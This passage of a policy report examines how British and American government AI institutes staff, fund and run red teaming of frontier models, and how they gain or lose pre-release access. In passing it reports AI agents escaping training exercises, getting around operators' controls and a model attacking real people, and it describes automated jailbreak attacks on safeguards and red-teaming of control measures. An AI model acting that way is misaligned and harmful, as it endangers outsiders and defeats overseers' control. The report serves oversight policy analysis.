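| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

The allowance makes up almost half of the top salary. An earlier notice listed the same total salaries with lower base pay, such as £68,770 at Level 7. AISI has since raised base pay at each level and cut the allowance by the same amount, so a Level 7 researcher gets about £1,690 more in pension contributions but the same total salary.

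These are high salaries for the civil service. Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* describes a director general job that pays £174,000 to oversee AISI, AI regulation and online safety, with a staff of 500. A Level 7 researcher earns 83% of that salary.

The comparison with AI companies matters more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector. Companies can also offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary. AISI can instead offer early access to several companies' models and freedom from pressure to ship a product.

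Governments that hire slowly can lose candidates who would have accepted the pay. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The civil service, however, normally has to fill its jobs through fair and open competition. The Commission regulates this process and can allow exceptions. AISI approached the Commission in 2024, and in the pilot that followed, the Commission approved appointments in small groups, on condition that AISI hired only for certain types of role and gave candidates technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors these appointments and publishes the more senior ones.

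The exceptions are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists 24-month appointments at AISI for a software engineering manager, research engineers and a chief information security officer, among others. One of the engineers was to lead work on societal impacts, so AISI evidently still planned some work on that subject after changing its name.

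A two-year contract is long enough for several exercises but short for comparing results over time. If the people who broke a safeguard in 2025 leave in 2027, their replacements may take longer to break its successor only because they are less skilled. A programme with many short contracts therefore needs good records of its methods and some permanent staff.

Everyone the Red Team hires must pass a criminal record check and get baseline personnel security standard clearance. AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and some roles need higher clearance. It may be able to hire people of any nationality, which helps because so few people have the skills. But vetting is harder when a candidate's history is mostly abroad, so the preference for further clearance probably narrows the field somewhat.

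The baseline check also does not guarantee a tester access to secret intelligence about weapons or hostile states. A programme can give work that needs such intelligence to a few people with higher clearance, or have an agency convert its secrets into a less sensitive form, as the NNSA did with its list.

### What Britain spends

AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time its parent department, DSIT (2026), published its annual report for 2025–26 in July. The staff figure covers the whole institute, not just the Red Team. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 included £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year.

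Even if 100 technical staff all earned the top salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year, just over a quarter of that average. The rest has to cover other staff, research grants, outside contractors and computing.

The government then broke up DSIT. Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science and technology funding during the reorganisation. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the new department to take 12 months to get going, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He wanted an assurance that AISI would keep up its momentum.

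In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* confirms that the Chancellor included it in the Budget. The Treasury didn't say how many years this covers. If it covers the same four years as the £240 million, AISI's average funding rises to £90 million a year. The Budget also provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The new unit will presumably try to hire some of the same people as AISI.

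Computing costs depend on the kind of test. At the median prices, the 23 completed runs of Zero Energy would have cost about $6,700 in total, roughly a month's pay for one of AISI's junior researchers. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs, which would have cost about $63,000 at ten cents each and more than $600,000 at a dollar each. Training a hostile stand-in model for a control test also takes computing power.

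AISI promises recruits "ample compute", which doesn't specify how much hardware or money is available. DSIT's report also mentions the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and £1 billion to expand national AI research computing 20-fold. Those projects serve British research generally, so they don't show how much computing a red team can use.

### The American centre in 2026

The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The ratio fits AISI's average budget of £60 million a year, or about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound. It doesn't seem to include the extra £120 million, which could lower the American share to one-twelfth. If the centre paid everyone AISI's top salary and pension, $10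 million would employ about 45 people and leave nothing for computing.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In July 2026, the Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Chris Fall, appointed in April, had resigned and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would be acting director. Quartz (2026) reports that the department gave no reason and promised to announce a new director in the coming weeks. In November, the centre still had no permanent director.

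In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reported that the White House had asked Fall's predecessor to resign within days of his starting in April. He had once worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the administration's feud with that company was the reason for the request. The Associated Press says he was fired.

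The Journal also reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put a new executive order into effect. The sources said that testing continued internally. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and describing the president's AI policy as the work of many agencies. In the statement quoted in the article, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

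In November, the Associated Press reported without qualification that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had been asking why since August, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. There is therefore little doubt about the halt, but accounts of who ordered it and why still rely on anonymous sources.

After the centre was renamed, some work still reached the public through a partner, Scale AI, which published DualChem. But a contractor's benchmark is a poor substitute for the public reports in which the centre used to compare models.

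OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more money and responsibility, which is some evidence that the company finds the centre's tests useful. OpenAI may also prefer a civilian centre it knows to the security agencies that could replace it. Analysts quoted by the Journal thought companies might worry that those agencies would delay their releases.

### Software for running tests and reading the results

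AISI built Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing models. Testers write a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Inspect then runs a model on the tasks, gives it any tools it is allowed, and records what it does. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Sharing a framework makes it easier for two institutes to run the same test and for new staff to start work quickly, but a bug in it could affect all of their results at once.

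Transcripts are easier to record than to read. AISI scanned about 40,000 old ones after the July incident. At half an hour each, one person would need about 11 years to read them all, so an AI model has to do most of the searching. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have 400 false alarms to read, which would take one person about five weeks. Setting the model to flag fewer transcripts would save time but miss more real cases.

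The Red Team also automates its attacks. In some projects, one language model attacks another and learns from the replies. In others, an algorithm searches directly for an effective attack. These tools let a small team test new versions of a safeguard much faster, though somebody still has to check whether an apparent success gave the attacker anything useful.

AISI's team is working to make alignment testing tools such as Petri more realistic and easier to control. Anthropic wrote Petri, so AISI has tested Anthropic's models partly with Anthropic's own software. The code is open and AISI changed it extensively, so this isn't a serious problem.

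### Contractors and divided loyalties

Outside companies can supply skills that a government needs only occasionally. SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy. Gray Swan ran the 2025 competition that drew almost 2,000 attackers, more than any institute could employ.

Scale AI's work with the American centre began with a research agreement in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its knowledge of how to build a test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make policy decisions itself.

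That is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Scale builds tests for both governments and private companies, and Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Fenkell says DualChem is trustworthy because models have never seen the questions. Its value therefore depends on Scale keeping the questions from its customers and from Meta, who could use them to get better scores.

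A contractor may also hesitate to embarrass a client. The AI companies that sponsored Gray Swan's competition had their own models tested in it, but the paper still reported failures by every model, so sponsorship evidently didn't prevent it from publishing bad results. Having several rivals as sponsors may have helped, since favouring one would have annoyed the others. A contractor with one large client is in a weaker position to report that client's failures.

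Governments can limit these conflicts by asking contractors to disclose which developers pay them, keeping some test questions in-house, and having their own staff re-mark a sample of the results. They also need to ask their own staff about conflicts. AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Some may still own shares in those companies, which Clymer and colleagues' rules for red teams would forbid.

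Britain is also accepting help directly from the companies. Its planned AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so it won't judge those companies' safeguards. But if AISI came to rely on such credits, a company could punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing them.

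### The smallest team for one exercise

The public accounts of the 2025 exercises don't give the number of government testers, so any minimum is an inference. Six full-time people and a part-time statistician could probably run a biological misuse exercise similar to AISI's work with OpenAI that summer, which lasted about four months.

Two of the six would specialize in adversarial machine learning and would work separately at first so that their attacks count as two trials. A software engineer would automate the attacks and keep the records. A cybersecurity specialist would look for flaws in the product around the model and keep the tests contained. A biologist would compare jailbroken answers with those of the helpful-only model.

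The sixth person would lead the exercise and know the threat well enough to question the developer's list of prohibited requests. Leading the exercise is a full-time job because it includes regular meetings with the developer and detailed reports. The statistician would help plan the tests and decide how strongly a failed attack suggests that the safeguards work.

Four experts were enough to break a chatbot's safeguards in a demonstration AISI gave reporters in 2026, but a demonstration doesn't require anyone to judge whether the answers are correct or to test the fixes. An alignment or control exercise would need an alignment researcher instead of the biologist, and probably a second engineer to build the simulated workplace.

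Six people paid at the middle of AISI's Level 5 range would cost about £256,000 in pay and pensions for four months. That is less than 0.5% of the institute's average annual budget, and even the American centre could afford it. But this team has only one biologist and one engineer, so the exercise could stop if either resigned. The team also couldn't test two companies' models at once, and developers don't schedule their releases around testing.

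## How governments get access to models, and how they lose it

In Britain and the United States, government testers get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In September 2026, UK AISI reportedly lost some of this access because the American government objected.

### What the agreements promise

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement sets up a framework for the institute to receive the company's "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

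The announcement doesn't define what counts as a major new model or give a minimum time for testing. It also doesn't say that a company must wait for the results before releasing the model, or that it must fix what the testers find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

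In May 2026, the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST described the work as safety research, testing and evaluation in its 2024 announcement, but as national security testing in the 2026 one. A developer might reasonably object that safeguards against romance scams, for example, have little to do with national security.

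Britain's arrangements go back to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments and developers agreed to collaborate on safety testing, according to the government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. These arrangements are also voluntary, so a company can give AISI the kind of deep access it had in the 2025 exercises for one model and none for the next.

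The public may not find out when this happens. In January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" on such testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This policy protects companies' release plans, but it makes it hard to notice when a test hasn't happened.

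### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

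Officials must also design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The executive order refers to government access up to 30 days before a model's release to the partners, which may happen much earlier than its public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* instead describes the access as coming 30 days before public release. A developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms.

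Even a full month would be short for improving safeguards, since AISI's 2025 exercise with OpenAI took about four months. The order also mainly covers what models can do. It doesn't mention biological weapons, alignment or attacks on safeguards, and it includes no request for developers' helpful-only models or classifier designs. Officials with a model might still test some of these areas, but they would need the developer's help to do it well.

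The section on access states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

On 4 August, administration officials met technology leaders to finalise the review process. It would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It would exclude models with published weights, although testing before release matters more for these models because it is the last chance to change them.

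Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October, objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that federal agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. However, an extra assessor would take time, and the review is already short.

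### Requests that are hard to refuse

Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A member of the House of Lords said on 16 June that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off access for anyone who wasn't a US citizen, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to an unnamed source cited in Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which cited The Information. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but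 it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* covers a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government to approve the partners who receive their most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources said the government was dictating access.

Both descriptions could be partly right. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". A government that can take a product off the market within hours has less need to make its requests compulsory. This pressure may give American testers access to models that a company would rather not share. It also gives the American government influence over whether anyone else can test them.

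### The withheld models

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test the model first. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

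The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. In the letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

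Anthropic gave the same explanation, but it doesn't account for the change. As Ticong notes, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and AISI still got to test it.

Without Mythos 5.1, AISI could still test Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available. It has the same underlying model but blocks some of the cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows vetted researchers to do. Testing Fable 5.1 as a customer would show how well those blocks work, but not what Mythos 5.1 does without them. Any advice would also come too late to change the safeguards before launch.

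On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models.

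That is a sensible reason to delay sharing a model that is unusually good at hacking, but it's less persuasive for models that are already public. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could use a released model like anyone else, and it included Opus 5.5 in its October study of the July incident.

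A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Confirmation from the other government involved makes the report much more credible. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded.

How long the policy had existed is less certain. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the American official as saying that it applied to "every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and a British minister told the Lords in June that AISI had also had early access to Mythos and Fable. This fits the policy only if the Americans had finished their own reviews first. Otherwise the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

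It is also uncertain whether the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it did, whereas Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request". No published account gives the date of the request, so it may have come after Anthropic's decision.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind about asking AI developers not to share models. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

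Narayan, by then AI minister, said in a speech the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google had announced Argon on 30 September but had given it only to selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for public release, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). So AISI had at least one important model before the public did.

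Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government and the companies to "retain" access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan's speech is good evidence that AISI was testing new models in October, but the accounts of the ban and its reversal rest on anonymous officials and newspaper reports.

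Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the restriction may have lasted longer. If the restriction is why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, it had been in effect for at least 40 days by 11 October, counting from the model's launch.

When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

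### What the law can compel

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. When asked about mandatory pre-deployment testing in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark promised AI legislation but didn't say whether it would make testing compulsory (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In August 2026, Sandle reported for Reuters that Britain still favoured a light-touch approach, closer to America's than to the European Union's.

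The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and fine their providers. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.

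A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has.

But the Act doesn't require developers to submit each new model for government testing before release. Its rules apply to companies that put models on the EU market, so a model that only American organisations can use may not be covered. A compliance evaluation may also differ from red teaming, because the Office could conclude that a company had done the adversarial testing the Act requires without attacking the safeguards itself.

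All the well-documented government exercises so far are British or American, and it is unclear whether the Commission has red-teamed any developer's safeguards. A legal right to access a model is of limited use without a team that can find new attacks.

### Evaluators, auditors and best practice

Testing a model shortly before release can be too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development. An agent that escapes from a training exercise can harm outsiders before anyone has asked a government to test it.

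One possible remedy is to put outside evaluators inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to doing it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model change during training, see internal incidents, and notice when managers ignored a warning. A government team that receives the model a few weeks before launch would miss much of this. But the company can ask embedded evaluators to leave, and evaluators who work beside its staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. The value of the pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish or report to a government without the company's permission.

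On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

Auditors usually check whether a company has followed its procedures, while red teams check whether its protections work. Suppose a company promises to test its classifier every month against the same 500 prompts. An auditor can confirm that it ran all 12 tests in a year, but a red team might need only an afternoon to find a prompt that gets past the classifier. Audits are still useful because they can reveal that a company skipped its tests or didn't fix the problems the tests found.

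AISI published its best-practice proposals on 12 October. It wants to work with developers on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the proposals as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation. Even a voluntary standard can gain some force if customers or insurers insist on it, but this usually takes years. Developers who expect to fail a strict standard also have a reason to argue for a weak one.

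Four days later, CAISSI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls. They recommend that developers red-team control measures before using them, and use AI for these attacks only where it couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers should also have independent evaluators assess their monitoring, and restart work only if senior leaders accept the risk.

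This was a notable step for the American centre, whose original remit as CAISI didn't mention control measures. The practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They give the centre no new right to test a company's controls.

### A legal right or a relationship

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues for more government testing, with a stronger CAISI and the federal government leading the testing of the most advanced models. He also wants legal requirements on developers, including independent audits and incident reporting. He argues that democratic governments, and not only AI companies, should make the critical decisions about safety.

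OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this, because one national process would be easier for it than different laws in every state. Lehane's proposal doesn't explicitly give officials a right to any model they ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would go further in one respect by making pre-deployment evaluation compulsory for certain models, according to the Congressional Research Service.

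The main argument for compulsory access is that a developer with weak safeguards has the most reason to avoid a test. Suppose five developers have equally capable models. Four volunteer for testing, and red teams need at least five hours to break each one's safeguards. The fifth, whose safeguards would fail in ten minutes, declines. The published results will look good, but an attacker can use the fifth model. A law that covered all five developers would let officials find the weakness.

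The best argument against compulsory access is that a law can make a company hand over a model more easily than it can make the company helpful. The 2025 exercises relied on close contact between the testers and the companies. A company that shared models only because it had to might send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers. Compulsory sharing also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems could attract malicious actors.

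Both governments have defended voluntary cooperation. Trump's order says that the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". De Zoete wrote in his September letter that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent the industry's biggest advances. The results partly support him, since these relationships led to repairs that a hostile inspection might not have achieved.

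But those relationships didn't get AISI access to Mythos 5.1, even though a test would have been especially useful because the institute had caught Mythos 5 attacking real people only weeks earlier. A law could guarantee a basic test of every sufficiently capable model without replacing cooperation. Companies that wanted a more thorough exercise could still agree to share their designs and engineers' time.

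Britain would have trouble enforcing such a law alone. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. If the White House told an American company not to share a model that British law required it to share, the company would probably obey the White House and delay its British launch, and AISI still wouldn't have tested the model. To prevent that, Britain would need an agreement with the US government as well as with the companies.
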